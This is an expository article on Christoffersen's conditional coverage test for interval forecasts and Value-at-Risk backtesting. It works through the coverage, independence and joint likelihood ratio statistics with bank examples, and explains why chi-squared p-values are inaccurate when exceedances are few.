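# Christoffersen's conditional coverage test for interval forecasts, and Monte Carlo p-values in small samples

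## Interval forecasts, exceedances and what correct coverage means

An interval forecast gives a range for a quantity not yet observed and the probability that the quantity will fall inside it. The conditional coverage test, which Peter Christoffersen proposed in *Evaluating interval forecasts* (1998), checks a series of such forecasts using only the record of which outcomes fell outside their intervals. If the forecasts are good, these misses occur about as often as the stated probability implies, and a miss on one date doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. Most of the work on the test comes from bank risk management, where misses are rare and the usual way of computing the test's p-values can be inaccurate. The standard remedy is to use simulated p-values, known as Monte Carlo p-values.

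Each evening, a forecaster gives a range with a stated 95% probability of containing the next day's highest temperature. If Monday evening's range is 14 to 21 °C, a high of 23 °C on Tuesday falls outside it and is called an exceedance. The range can change every day, but the nominal exceedance rate p, the share of exceedances the forecaster promises, stays at 0.05. The exceedance indicator I_t equals 1 if the outcome at date t is an exceedance and 0 otherwise, so a year of forecasts gives a sequence of 365 zeros and ones.

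Other writers call an exceedance a violation, an exception or a hit, but "hit" can also mean the opposite. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, set their hit series to 1 when the outcome falls inside the interval, while most authors on bank risk set it to 1 when the outcome falls outside.

Most of the literature grew out of banks' use of Value-at-Risk (VaR), a forecast of the loss that a portfolio will exceed with probability p. If a bank reports a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) treats VaR as an interval forecast with only one bound, since a gain of any size is inside the interval. Regulation made the subject urgent. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk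 Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes US rules, in force from January 1998, under which a large trading bank set aside capital in proportion to its own VaR figures. The multiplier was three if the bank had at most four exceedances in the last 250 trading days, and rose to four if it had ten or more.

The indicator ignores how far a loss exceeds the VaR. A loss just past the VaR and a loss ten times as large both give I_t = 1. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, regard this as a major drawback of VaR as a risk measure. The test is still fair to the forecast, because the forecast specifies only how often losses should exceed the VaR.

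### The same rate with a different pattern

A series of forecasts has unconditional coverage if exceedances occur at rate p on average. That leaves their timing open. Here are two records of twenty forecasts each, from forecasters who issue 80% intervals, so that p = 0.20:

```
Scattered:  0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
Clustered:  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0
```

Both rows have four exceedances in twenty dates, which matches the intended rate of one in five. If the four exceedances fell at random, each of the 4,845 possible arrangements would be equally likely. No two exceedances are adjacent in 2,380 of these, about half, as in the scattered row. All four are consecutive in only 17, as in the clustered row. In the clustered row, three of the four exceedances were followed by another, compared with only one of the fifteen dates without an exceedance (excluding the last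 date, which has no successor). A user of those intervals could therefore have used an exceedance on one date to help predict whether there would be one on the next.

Independence means that an exceedance is no more or less likely after an earlier exceedance. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives an extreme violation, a 1% VaR whose exceedances always come in pairs. After the first of a pair, the chance of another the next day is 100%, so the VaR for that day should have been much larger.

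Exceedances usually cluster because the outcome has become more uncertain and the interval has not widened to match. An interval of constant width can be too wide in quiet periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, yet still have correct coverage on average. This also applies outside banking. *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on contracts whose prices reflect the odds of future events, gives the same explanation for clustered exceedances in hourly price intervals.

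Historical simulation is a popular method of computing VaR. A bank takes its current portfolio, works out what it would have returned on each of the last 250 or 500 trading days, and sorts the results. With 500 returns, the 1% VaR is the fifth-worst. The method appeals to practitioners largely because it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it gives a return from almost two years ago the same weight as yesterday's.

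Suppose that returns are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 throughout the 500-day window, so the 1% VaR is about 2.33. If the standard deviation then doubles overnight, the chance of a loss beyond 2.33 rises from 1% to about 12%. The VaR barely moves, because it is set by the fifth-worst return in the window, and one new return can shift that by only one place in the ranking. After 25 days at the higher volatility, the window still holds 475 returns from the calm period. The VaR has risen to roughly 2.56, and the chance of an exceedance is still about 10%. The bank should expect two or three exceedances over those 25 days, although a correct 1% VaR would be exceeded on average only once in a hundred days.

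The method also errs when nothing new has happened. Engle and Manganelli (1999) point out in *CAViaR* that, with a one-year window, the VaR can drop sharply a year after a very bad day simply because that day has left the sample. Pritsker (2001) notes in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* that large losses raise the measured risk but large gains do not, even though a large move in either direction can signal turbulence.

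Christoffersen and Pelletier reproduce data on six large US commercial banks that had fewer exceedances than their VaR forecasts implied. By count alone these banks were too cautious, but their exceedances were large and seemed to cluster, both in time and across banks. Clustering matters because several large losses in quick succession can exhaust a bank's capital before it has time to rebuild. Campbell suggests that four exceedances in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, though under the US rules only the eight would have raised the bank's capital multiplier.

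### Coverage at every date

Correct coverage therefore has to hold date by date. Write H_t for everything known when the forecaster issued the forecast for date t, including past outcomes, past intervals and any other news. Conditional coverage is the requirement that

E[I_t | H_t] = p for every t.

Because I_t is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of an exceedance. The condition means that this probability is p, whatever was known in advance. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, treat it as one case of the general rule that a good forecast's error should not be predictable from information available when the forecast was made. Formally, I_t − p is a martingale difference sequence, which means that the expected value of its next term is zero whatever has happened so far.

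A strong result follows if H_t includes the earlier indicators, as it does when each outcome is known before the next forecast goes out. If the probability of an exceedance is p given everything in H_t, it is also p given only the past indicators, because averaging a constant over the remaining information leaves the constant:

P(I_t = 1 | I_1, …, I_(t−1)) = E[ E[I_t | H_t] | I_1, …, I_(t−1) ] = p.

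The probability of a whole string of zeros and ones is the probability of its first entry, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Every entry that is 1 contributes a factor p, and every 0 contributes 1 − p, whatever came before. A particular string of n indicators with k exceedances therefore has probability

P(I_1 = i_1, …, I_n = i_n) = p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

That is the distribution of n independent Bernoulli(p) draws, each of which is an exceedance with probability p. The probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its entries, which is why the 4,845 arrangements above were equally likely.

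This step from unpredictable to independent is valid only for variables with two values, because the mean of a 0/1 variable fixes its whole distribution. Daily stock returns can have an unpredictable mean and still be dependent, since a turbulent day makes turbulence the next day more likely. Christoffersen used the result to turn a vague requirement for intervals into a precise hypothesis about a sequence of zeros and ones.

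The converse is false, because exceedances can be independent and occur at the right rate even when the forecaster ignores useful information. Suppose the temperature forecaster ignores the wind. A south wind blows on one day in five, independently of other days, and anyone can tell the evening before that it is coming. The chance of an exceedance is 21% with a south wind and 1% otherwise. The average is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%, and the exceedances are independent of one another, so the record of zeros and ones shows no fault. The forecaster could still improve the intervals by making them wider before a south wind and narrower on other days.

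Engle and Manganelli construct a more extreme case, in which a random draw sets the VaR each day. With probability p the VaR is so low that an exceedance is almost certain, and otherwise it is so high that an exceedance is almost impossible. The exceedance indicators are independent and have the right rate, but the VaR contains no information about the portfolio, and anyone who sees it can be almost certain whether an exceedance will follow. Campbell's review treats independence and the right rate as a complete characterization of an accurate VaR, which overlooks cases like this one.

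Coverage is therefore always relative to an information set. Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, distinguishes the forecaster's information from the examiner's and notes that a forecast can be correct relative to one but not the other. An examiner who looks only at past exceedances uses a very small part of H_t.

### From counting exceedances to testing their order

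The best-known earlier test comes from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). It compares the observed share of exceedances with p and rejects the forecasts if the gap is too large in either direction. As Berkowitz and colleagues note, the test assumes that exceedances are independent. It would give the same result for the scattered and clustered rows above.

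Christoffersen objected in 1998 that most of the literature tested only average coverage. Forecasters and their critics implicitly assumed that forecast errors had a constant variance, even where that was clearly false. He proposed a framework for conditional evaluation and applied it to exchange rate forecasting methods that risk managers were recommending at the time. His test checks both the exceedance rate and whether an exceedance at one date changes the chance of one at the next. Many other conditional tests have followed, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, a 2026 paper on forecast evaluation, still treats Christoffersen's as their starting point.

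### How a statistical test reaches a decision

Each of these tests starts with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the examiner treats as true unless the data make it hard to believe. Kupiec's is that exceedances occur at rate p, and Christoffersen's is that the indicators are independent Bernoulli(p) draws.

A likelihood ratio measures how badly the null hypothesis fits compared with the best alternative. The likelihood of a record is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose the scattered row came from a forecaster who promised 95% intervals. With an exceedance rate of 0.05, the probability of that exact row is 0.05^4 × 0.95^16, or about 0.0000028. With the best-fitting rate, which is the observed 0.20, the probability is about 0.000045, roughly 16 times higher. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, here about 5.6. It is zero when the null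 hypothesis fits as well as the best alternative, and it grows as the fit worsens.

Whether 5.6 is large depends on how the statistic varies when the null hypothesis is true. In long records it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of restrictions the null hypothesis imposes, which is one here because the null hypothesis fixes the exceedance rate. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed, and is unrelated to the nominal exceedance rate p. For 5.6 with one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.018. An examiner who rejects whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 would reject here, though twenty forecasts are very few for this approximation.

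Size and power describe how well such a procedure works. Its size is how often it rejects when the null hypothesis is true. An examiner who chooses a 5% significance level wants a size of 5%. If the size is larger, the test rejects good forecasters more often than intended. The procedure's power is how often it rejects when the null hypothesis is false in some stated way. Lopez warns that a test with low power will often pass an inaccurate VaR model. Low power can be a problem even for a test that only counts exceedances. According to Campbell, Kupiec's test on one year of daily data has only a 65% chance of detecting a bank that reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR.

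## The coverage, independence and conditional coverage statistics

Suppose a bank reports a one-day 1% VaR on each of 250 trading days and has three exceedances. That is close to the 2.5 expected from a correct VaR, but two of the three fell on consecutive days. Christoffersen's test computes three likelihood ratio statistics from such a record. LR_uc measures the evidence against the 1% exceedance rate. LR_ind measures the evidence that an exceedance on one day changes the chance of another on the next. LR_cc measures the evidence against the joint hypothesis that the rate is correct and the exceedances are independent.

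All three need only a small table of counts. Write T_ij for the number of times state j comes directly after state i, where 1 is an exceedance and 0 is none. If no exceedance falls on the first or last date, the bank's table is:

| | Next date: no exceedance | Next date: exceedance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No exceedance** | T_00 = 244 | T_01 = 2 | T_0 = 246 |
| **Exceedance** | T_10 = 2 | T_11 = 1 | T_1 = 3 |

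The isolated exceedance and the adjacent pair each follow a quiet day and are followed by one, so T_01 = 2 and T_10 = 2. The step from the first day of the pair to the second gives T_11 = 1. The remaining 244 of the 249 steps go from one quiet day to another, so T_00 = 244.

The first date has no predecessor, so its outcome can't be the end of a step. Christoffersen and Pelletier, and Berkowitz and colleagues, therefore condition every test on the first outcome, I_1, and work with the probability of the outcomes after it. For the bank, that leaves n = 249 outcomes, of which k = T_01 + T_11 = 3 are exceedances.

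### The exceedance rate

LR_uc is the statistic of Kupiec's test. Its null hypothesis is that the indicators are independent Bernoulli(π) draws with π = p. The alternative keeps the independence but lets π take any value. Under either hypothesis, a record with k exceedances in n outcomes has probability

L(π) = π^k (1 − π)^(n−k).

The best-fitting π is the one that maximizes ln L(π) = k ln π + (n − k) ln(1 − π). Setting the derivative, k/π − (n − k)/(1 − π), to zero gives π̂ = k/n, the observed share of exceedances (the hat marks an estimate). The statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

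LR_uc = 2 [ln L(π̂) − ln L(p)].

It has one degree of freedom, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) attributes to the single restriction π = p. For the bank, π̂ = 3/249, or about 0.0120, and the arithmetic is:

```
ln L(p)  = 3 ln(0.01)  + 246 ln(0.99)    = -13.8155 - 2.4724 = -16.2879
ln L(π̂)  = 3 ln(3/249) + 246 ln(246/249) = -13.2565 - 2.9819 = -16.2384

LR_uc    = 2 × (16.2879 - 16.2384) = 0.099
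```

The promised rate fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting rate. The chi-squared p-value is about 0.75, so this test gives no reason to doubt the bank's promised rate.

LR_uc ignores the order of the exceedances, which is why Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, considers it of limited use.

### What follows an exceedance

A test can detect bunching only if its alternative hypothesis lets the probability of an exceedance vary. Christoffersen let it depend on the previous outcome, which makes the indicators a first-order Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. The chain has two unknown probabilities, π_01 for an exceedance after a date without one and π_11 for an exceedance after a date with one.

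The likelihood is a product with one factor for each step. If a record begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, for instance, its four steps contribute (1 − π_01), π_01, π_11 and (1 − π_11). Collecting equal factors over the whole record gives

L(π_01, π_11) = (1 − π_01)^T_00 · π_01^T_01 · (1 − π_11)^T_10 · π_11^T_11.

This is two Bernoulli likelihoods multiplied together. One covers the T_0 dates that came after a quiet date and contains only π_01, while the other covers the T_1 dates that came after an exceedance and contains only π_11. The examiner can therefore maximize each separately, exactly as for LR_uc, and gets

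π̂_01 = T_01 / T_0 and π̂_11 = T_11 / T_1.

The bank's estimates are 2/246, or 0.8%, and 1/3, or 33%.

Independence means that π_01 = π_11. Under this null hypothesis the common value can be anything, so p plays no part. A forecaster who promises 5% exceedances and delivers 20% can have a perfect record on independence. When the two probabilities are equal, the Markov likelihood collapses to L(π), and its best fit is again π̂ = k/n. The statistic compares that fit with the fit of two separate rates:

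LR_ind = 2 [ln L(π̂_01, π̂_11) − ln L(π̂)].

It has one degree of freedom, because the null hypothesis replaces two free probabilities with one. For the bank (the total comes from unrounded terms):

```
244 ln(244/246) =  -1.9918
  2 ln(2/246)   =  -9.6244
  2 ln(2/3)     =  -0.8109
  1 ln(1/3)     =  -1.0986
ln L(π̂_01, π̂_11) = -13.5258

LR_ind = 2 × (16.2384 - 13.5258) = 5.425
```

The chi-squared p-value is about 0.020, low enough to reject independence at the 5% level. But this result depends on a single pair of consecutive exceedances. If the bank's three exceedances had all been isolated, T_11 would be 0 and LR_ind would be 0.07.

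The table above is an ordinary contingency table for testing whether two groups have the same rate. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* recasts the likelihood ratio tests in that form, using Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)²/expected over the cells. In long records it has the same limiting distribution as the likelihood ratio. For the bank's exceedance rate the two nearly agree, with Pearson's statistic at 0.11 and the likelihood ratio at 0.10. For independence, Pearson's statistic is 26.3 and LR_ind is 5.4. Pearson's is so large because it divides by the expected count in each cell, and under independence the expected count for adjacent exceedances is only 3 × 3/249 = 0.036. The gap is so large that at least one of the two statistics must be far from its chi-squared limit.

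LR_ind is also two-sided. It grows whenever π̂_11 differs from π̂_01, so too few adjacent exceedances can lead to a rejection as well as too many. The two rows of twenty 80% forecasts shown earlier both have an LR_uc of 0.01. The clustered row has an LR_ind of 7.71. The scattered row has no adjacent exceedances, but its LR_ind is 2.16 rather than zero because four exceedances placed at random would often include an adjacent pair. The same pattern in a longer record would be much stronger evidence against independence. With 250 forecasts and 50 exceedances, no two adjacent and none first or last, LR_ind is 25.4.

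A forecaster could produce such a record by overreacting, issuing a much wider interval after every exceedance. Exceedances would then almost never fall on consecutive dates, and the extra width would be wasted. This fault is very different from failing to notice turbulence, so an examiner should check the sign of π̂_11 − π̂_01 before calling a rejection "clustering". An examiner who cares only about clustering can take the square root of LR_ind, give it the sign of that difference, and compare it with the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The bank's value is 2.33, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.010.

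*Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) notes that LR_ind, with its Markov alternative, measures only dependence between consecutive days. Three exceedances on days 100, 102 and 104 look like a cluster, but they give the same table and the same LR_ind of 0.07 as three on days 50, 120 and 200. Lopez points out that an examiner could also specify dependence on earlier dates, and that the 1998 paper offers an alternative based on runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same state. An unusually small number of runs is a sign of clustering. The bank's record has five runs, and would have seven if all three exceedances were isolated.

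### Why the two statistics add up

The conditional coverage statistic has the null hypothesis π_01 = π_11 = p. It compares the best-fitting Markov chain directly with the promised rate:

LR_cc = 2 [ln L(π̂_01, π̂_11) − ln L(p)].

The null hypothesis of LR_cc sets both probabilities equal to p, so there are two degrees of freedom. *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) correctly builds LR_cc by adding an independence component to Kupiec's statistic, but gives the null hypothesis only as equality of the two probabilities. That is the null hypothesis of LR_ind, which does not require their common value to be p.

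To see why the components add, subtract and then add back the log-likelihood of the best constant rate:

LR_cc = 2 [ln L(π̂_01, π̂_11) − ln L(π̂)] + 2 [ln L(π̂) − ln L(p)] = LR_ind + LR_uc.

The constant-rate likelihood L(π̂) is the likelihood under the alternative hypothesis in LR_uc and under the null in LR_ind, so it cancels when the two statistics are added to give LR_cc. The bank's LR_cc is 2 × (16.2879 − 13.5258) = 5.524, which equals LR_uc + LR_ind = 0.099 + 5.425.

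LR_cc equals the sum of LR_uc and LR_ind only if all three are computed from the same outcomes. In practice, examiners often compute LR_uc from every forecast, as Kupiec's test normally does, and the other two from the transitions. For the bank this makes little difference, since using all 250 dates changes LR_uc only from 0.099 to 0.095. It matters more when the first outcome is an exceedance. For example, if 250 forecasts have four exceedances, with one on the first date, none on the last and no two adjacent, LR_uc is 0.77 from all 250 outcomes but 0.10 from the last 249. Using the first value makes the sum too high by 0.67.

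A worse error makes LR_ind wrong while the identity LR_cc = LR_uc + LR_ind still appears to hold. Mohammadi Basatini and Rezakhah (2018), in *Markov Switch Smooth Transition HYGARCH Model*, derive the sum line by line, but their printed formula for LR_ind uses all the forecasts in the constant-rate likelihood and only the transitions in the Markov likelihood. The constant-rate terms still cancel in the sum, but LR_ind now compares the probability of 250 outcomes under one hypothesis with the probability of 249 under the other. For the record with an exceedance on the first date, the formula taken literally gives an LR_ind of 8.64, which clearly rejects independence even though no two exceedances are adjacent. Conditioning both likelihoods on the first observation gives 0.10.

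LR_cc can also be split according to what happened the day before. Under the null hypothesis every factor in the likelihood involves p, so L(p) separates into a part for dates after a quiet day and a part for dates after an exceedance. Each part gives its own coverage test:

```
After no exceedance:  2 exceedances in 246 dates, against p = 0.01   0.093
After an exceedance:  1 exceedance  in   3 dates, against p = 0.01   5.431
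LR_cc                                                                5.524
```

This split explains what a joint rejection means. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (2022), a paper on forecasting extreme market returns, interprets a joint rejection as a significant bias in the forecasts that follow an exceedance or in those that follow a day without one. For the bank, nearly all of LR_cc comes from the three dates after an exceedance, one of which also had an exceedance, and almost none comes from the 246 dates after a day without one.

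The chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom has a simple tail. The probability of a value above x is e^(−x/2). The p-value of LR_cc is therefore the likelihood ratio itself, L(p) / L(π̂_01, π̂_11), which for the bank is e^(−2.762), or about 0.063. Here are the three results together:

| Statistic | Null hypothesis | Degrees of freedom | Bank's value | Chi-squared p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
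| LR_uc | π = p | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| LR_ind | π_01 = π_11 | 1 | 5.43 | 0.020 |
| LR_cc | π_01 = π_11 = p | 2 | 5.52 | 0.063 |

With only three exceedances, these p-values are less accurate than simulated ones. At the 5% level, the examiner using the table rejects independence but does not reject conditional coverage in the joint test, even though conditional coverage includes independence.

### What the joint test hides

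LR_cc is the sum of LR_uc and LR_ind, but its critical value is less than the sum of theirs. At the 5% level, the critical value is 3.84 for LR_uc and for LR_ind, which have one degree of freedom each, and 5.99 for LR_cc, which has two. *GARCH-UGH* (2021), a paper on estimating extreme VaR, treats the critical value for two degrees of freedom as twice the value for one, which would be 7.68. It concludes that checking LR_uc and LR_ind is exactly equivalent to checking LR_uc and LR_cc. The bank's record is a counterexample, because it passes LR_uc and LR_cc but fails LR_ind.

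The joint test allows for chance variation in two quantities, so it can miss a clear failure in one if the other fits unusually well. When the observed exceedance rate equals p, LR_uc is zero, and the joint test rejects at 5% only if LR_ind reaches 5.99. With one degree of freedom, that value has a p-value of about 0.014, so an examiner who runs only the joint test is in effect testing independence at the 1.4% level. The joint test can also reject when neither separate test does. If LR_uc and LR_ind are both 3.5, neither is significant at 5%, but their sum of 7 has a joint p-value of 0.03.

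The joint test can also hide a fault in coverage. Mohammadi Basatini and Rezakhah tested 10% VaR forecasts for 500 days of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so they expected 50 exceedances. Their preferred model had 35. Its LR_uc was 5.527, well above 3.84, with a p-value of about 0.019. But LR_ind was only 0.248, so LR_cc was 5.775 and the model passed the joint test. A simpler version had 33 exceedances and an LR_cc of 7.364, and failed. They counted the joint pass in favor of their model, yet both versions were far too cautious, and to nearly the same degree. A reader given only LR_cc would see that one passed and the other failed, but not that they shared this fault.

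A rejection by LR_cc does not identify the cause, which could be too many exceedances, too few, clustering, or unusually few adjacent pairs. These problems need different fixes. A bank with too many exceedances at all times might raise its VaR, whereas one with clustered exceedances needs a model that responds faster to volatility. The examiner should report LR_uc and LR_ind alongside LR_cc, and preferably the four counts too, since anyone can recompute all three statistics from them.

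The parts also do not perfectly separate a wrong exceedance rate from clustering. LR_uc assumes independence even under its alternative hypothesis, and clustering makes the number of exceedances more variable than it would be under independence. In Campbell's example, where exceedances always come in pairs, the variance of the yearly count is roughly double what LR_uc assumes. LR_uc will then reject too often even if the long-run rate is right. A significant LR_uc is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong rate when LR_ind is also significant.

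How much weight to give coverage and independence depends on what the forecast is for. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, distinguish a long-run VaR, suited to setting a stable capital requirement, from one that a bank updates with current conditions to monitor its risk. For a long-run VaR, they emphasize coverage over a long horizon. They expect independent exceedances from a well-predicted VaR that follows current conditions. They estimate that extreme daily losses on the S&P 500 between 1961 and 2022 came in clusters of roughly four to six losses on average. A constant VaR for that index could therefore have the right exceedance rate over decades and still fail on independence. That would be a serious defect in a daily risk forecast, but a much less serious one in a VaR meant to stay stable.

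### Coding conventions and empty cells

Published formulas and software differ in ways that can cause errors. Weron's (2007) MATLAB function *CHRISTOF* returns all three statistics and their p-values, but it codes an outcome inside the interval as 1, whereas this section codes an exceedance as 1. If the user follows that coding and enters the coverage probability, 0.99, instead of the exceedance probability, 0.01, the statistics don't change, because swapping the labels of the two states only rearranges the table. Entering 0.99 with this section's exceedance indicators makes LR_uc more than 2,000 for the bank, so the error is easy to notice.

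Signs and subscripts also need care. The formulas in Christoffersen and Pelletier's working paper multiply the larger log-likelihood minus the smaller by −2, which would make every statistic negative; the factor should be 2. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* puts the current state before the previous one in its subscripts, so its T_01 corresponds to T_10 here. A record must leave the exceedance state before entering it again, so these two counts never differ by more than one, and confusing them does little damage.

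Empty cells are a more common problem. With a correct 1% VaR, the expected number of adjacent pairs in a year is 249 × 0.01², or about 0.025, so T_11 is nearly always zero. The estimate π̂_11 is then zero as well, and the log-likelihood contains the term 0 · ln 0. Software that evaluates it literally will return an error or a missing value. The convention is to set the term to zero, because x ln x approaches zero as x does. Christoffersen and Pelletier instead use a reduced likelihood when T_11 = 0:

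L(π_01) = (1 − π_01)^T_00 · π_01^T_01.

Dropping everything that involves π_11 gives the same result, because the factor (1 − π̂_11)^T_10 equals 1 when π̂_11 = 0. The same convention covers T_01 = 0 and T_10 = 0. The latter occurs when a single run of exceedances lasts until the end of the record and π̂_11 = 1.

π_11 cannot be estimated under any convention when there are no exceedances, because T_1 is then zero and π̂_11 is 0/0. (The same happens if the only exceedance falls on the last date, because nothing follows it.) LR_uc can still be computed with no exceedances. Since π̂ = 0, the likelihood L(π̂) equals 1 and LR_uc = −2n ln(1 − p), or 5.00 for a year of 1% forecasts. The Markov likelihood no longer depends on π_11, so the Markov model can't fit better than a constant rate. Setting LR_ind to zero is therefore consistent with the formula, and makes LR_cc equal to LR_uc. But that zero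 reflects a lack of data, so an examiner should report independence as untested rather than passed. The degrees of freedom also become doubtful, and the chi-squared p-value for 5.00 is 0.025 with one degree of freedom but 0.082 with two.

With a single exceedance, π̂_11 is defined but must equal zero, since there is no other exceedance to follow it. In a record of 250 forecasts, LR_ind is then 0.008 wherever the exceedance falls from the second date to the second-last, which is too small to reject independence.

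## Why the chi-squared approximation fails with few exceedances

The chi-squared p-values used so far, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* also uses for LR_uc, rely on a theorem about the limit as the sample size goes to infinity. But a bank checking its 1% VaR usually has only a year or two of data.

The number of forecasts, T, is a poor guide to whether a record is long enough. LR_uc depends on the data only through the number of exceedances, whose expected value is Tp, and the chi-squared approximation needs that number to behave roughly like a normal variable. LR_ind also depends on T_11, the number of adjacent pairs of exceedances. If the forecasts are correct, each of the T − 1 steps in the record is such a pair with probability p², so the expected number of pairs is about Tp². When p is small, this is tiny:

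| Forecasts (T) | p | Expected exceedances | Expected adjacent pairs | Chance of no adjacent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 97.6% |
| 250 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.62 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | 9.2% |

Going from 1% to 5% forecasts multiplies the expected number of exceedances by five and the expected number of adjacent pairs by 25. A thousand forecasts at 1%, about four years of trading days, contain less information about adjacent pairs than 250 forecasts at 5%. Berkowitz and colleagues likewise warn that the "effective sample size" in risk management can be quite small.

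### One year of 1% forecasts, counted exactly

The size of the coverage test needs no approximation, because under the null hypothesis the number of exceedances has a binomial distribution. With 250 forecasts and p = 0.01, only a few outcomes are at all likely. (LR_uc here uses all 250 outcomes, which is why a record with no exceedances gives 5.03 rather than 5.00.)

| Exceedances | Probability | LR_uc | Chi-squared p-value |
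|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 5.03 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 3.56 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 5.50 | 0.019 |
| 8 or more | 0.4% | 7.73 or more | 0.005 or less |

At the 5% level, the test rejects when LR_uc exceeds 3.84. This happens with no exceedances or with seven or more, so the true size is 8.1% + 1.4%, or about 9.5%. At the 10% level, the critical value is 2.71, six exceedances also lead to rejection, and the size is 12.2%. At the 1% level, the critical value is 6.63, only eight or more exceedances lead to rejection, and the size is 0.4%. The test therefore rejects correct forecasts nearly twice as often as intended at the 5% level and less than half as often as intended at the 1% level.

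The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee behind the global bank capital rules, publishes the same binomial probabilities: 10.8% for five or more exceedances, 4.1% for six or more, and 1.4% for seven or more. Because five or more exceedances raised the capital multiplier under the US rules described earlier, a bank with a correct VaR would have faced a higher multiplier about one year in nine.

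At the 5% level, about 85% of the coverage test's false rejections come from years with no exceedances. The test gives such a year a p-value of 0.025 and rejects the VaR as too cautious, even though a correct VaR has no exceedances in about one year in twelve.

The likelihood ratio gives an empty count a great deal of weight. The chi-squared distribution enters because, for large counts, LR_uc is close to

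(k − Tp)² / (Tp(1 − p)),

the squared distance of the count k from its expected value, measured in standard deviations. If k is roughly normal, its squared distance is roughly chi-squared. For a year with no exceedances this expression equals 2.53, which would not lead to rejection even at the 10% level. LR_uc is about twice as large. A rare event with expected count m fails to occur with probability of about e^(−m), whereas the best-fitting alternative, a rate of zero, gives its absence a probability of 1. Twice the log of that ratio is 2m, and the squared distance is only about m.

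If a record has no exceedances, LR_uc is about twice the expected number of exceedances. The coverage test therefore starts to reject empty records at the 5% level once the expected number passes about 1.92, when correct forecasts still produce an empty record about 14.5% of the time. For 1% forecasts, LR_uc for an empty record is 3.839 with 191 forecasts, just under the critical value of 3.841, and the test rejects correct forecasts 1.3% of the time. With 192 forecasts, LR_uc is 3.859 and the test rejects them 15.9% of the time.

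The distribution of LR_uc is still visibly discrete with two years of data. Lopez simulated 10,000 records of 500 forecasts with p = 0.01 and found that LR_uc rejected 7.5% of them at both the nominal 5% and 10% levels. The two rates match because no possible number of exceedances gives a statistic between the critical values, 2.71 and 3.84. One exceedance gives 4.81 and ten give 3.91, while two give 2.35 and nine give 2.61. Both tests therefore reject exactly the records with at most one exceedance or at least ten, which have an exact probability of 7.1%.

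### When no two exceedances are adjacent

In a year of 1% forecasts, 97.6% of correct records have T_11 = 0. LR_ind then says almost nothing about the order of the exceedances, because it becomes a function of how many there were. Suppose there are k exceedances, none adjacent and none on the first or last date. Writing n for the T − 1 steps, T_1 = T_01 = T_10 = k, and the formula for LR_ind simplifies to

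LR_ind = 2 [n ln n − 2(n − k) ln(n − k) + (n − 2k) ln(n − 2k)] ≈ 2k² / (n − k).

The bracket is a second difference of x ln x, taken at points k apart. The second derivative of x ln x is 1/x, so the bracket is close to k²/(n − k). When exceedances are rare, LR_ind is therefore roughly 2T_1²/T.

If k exceedances fall at random among T dates, the expected number of adjacent pairs is about k²/T. If there are none, the likelihood ratio statistic is about 2k²/T, which corresponds to the 2m in the previous calculation.

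When no two exceedances fall on consecutive days, LR_ind is close to zero for the counts a correct 1% VaR usually produces. Three exceedances give 0.07 and six give 0.30, with chi-squared p-values of 0.79 and 0.59. The chi-squared p-value exceeds 0.5 in about 97% of records from a correct VaR, whereas a valid p-value would do so in about half. Without consecutive exceedances, LR_ind reaches even the 10% critical value only when there are about 18 exceedances in the year, seven times the expected number.

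Rejection therefore requires at least one adjacent pair, and one is often enough. These are the values for a 250-day record with exactly one pair:

| Exceedances in total | LR_ind | Chi-squared p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.49 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 5.43 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 2.42 | 0.12 |

The statistic falls as the number of exceedances rises, because a pair is then more likely to occur by chance. Adding up the probabilities of the records that lead to rejection gives a true size of about 1.4% at the nominal 5% level and 1.9% at the nominal 10% level.

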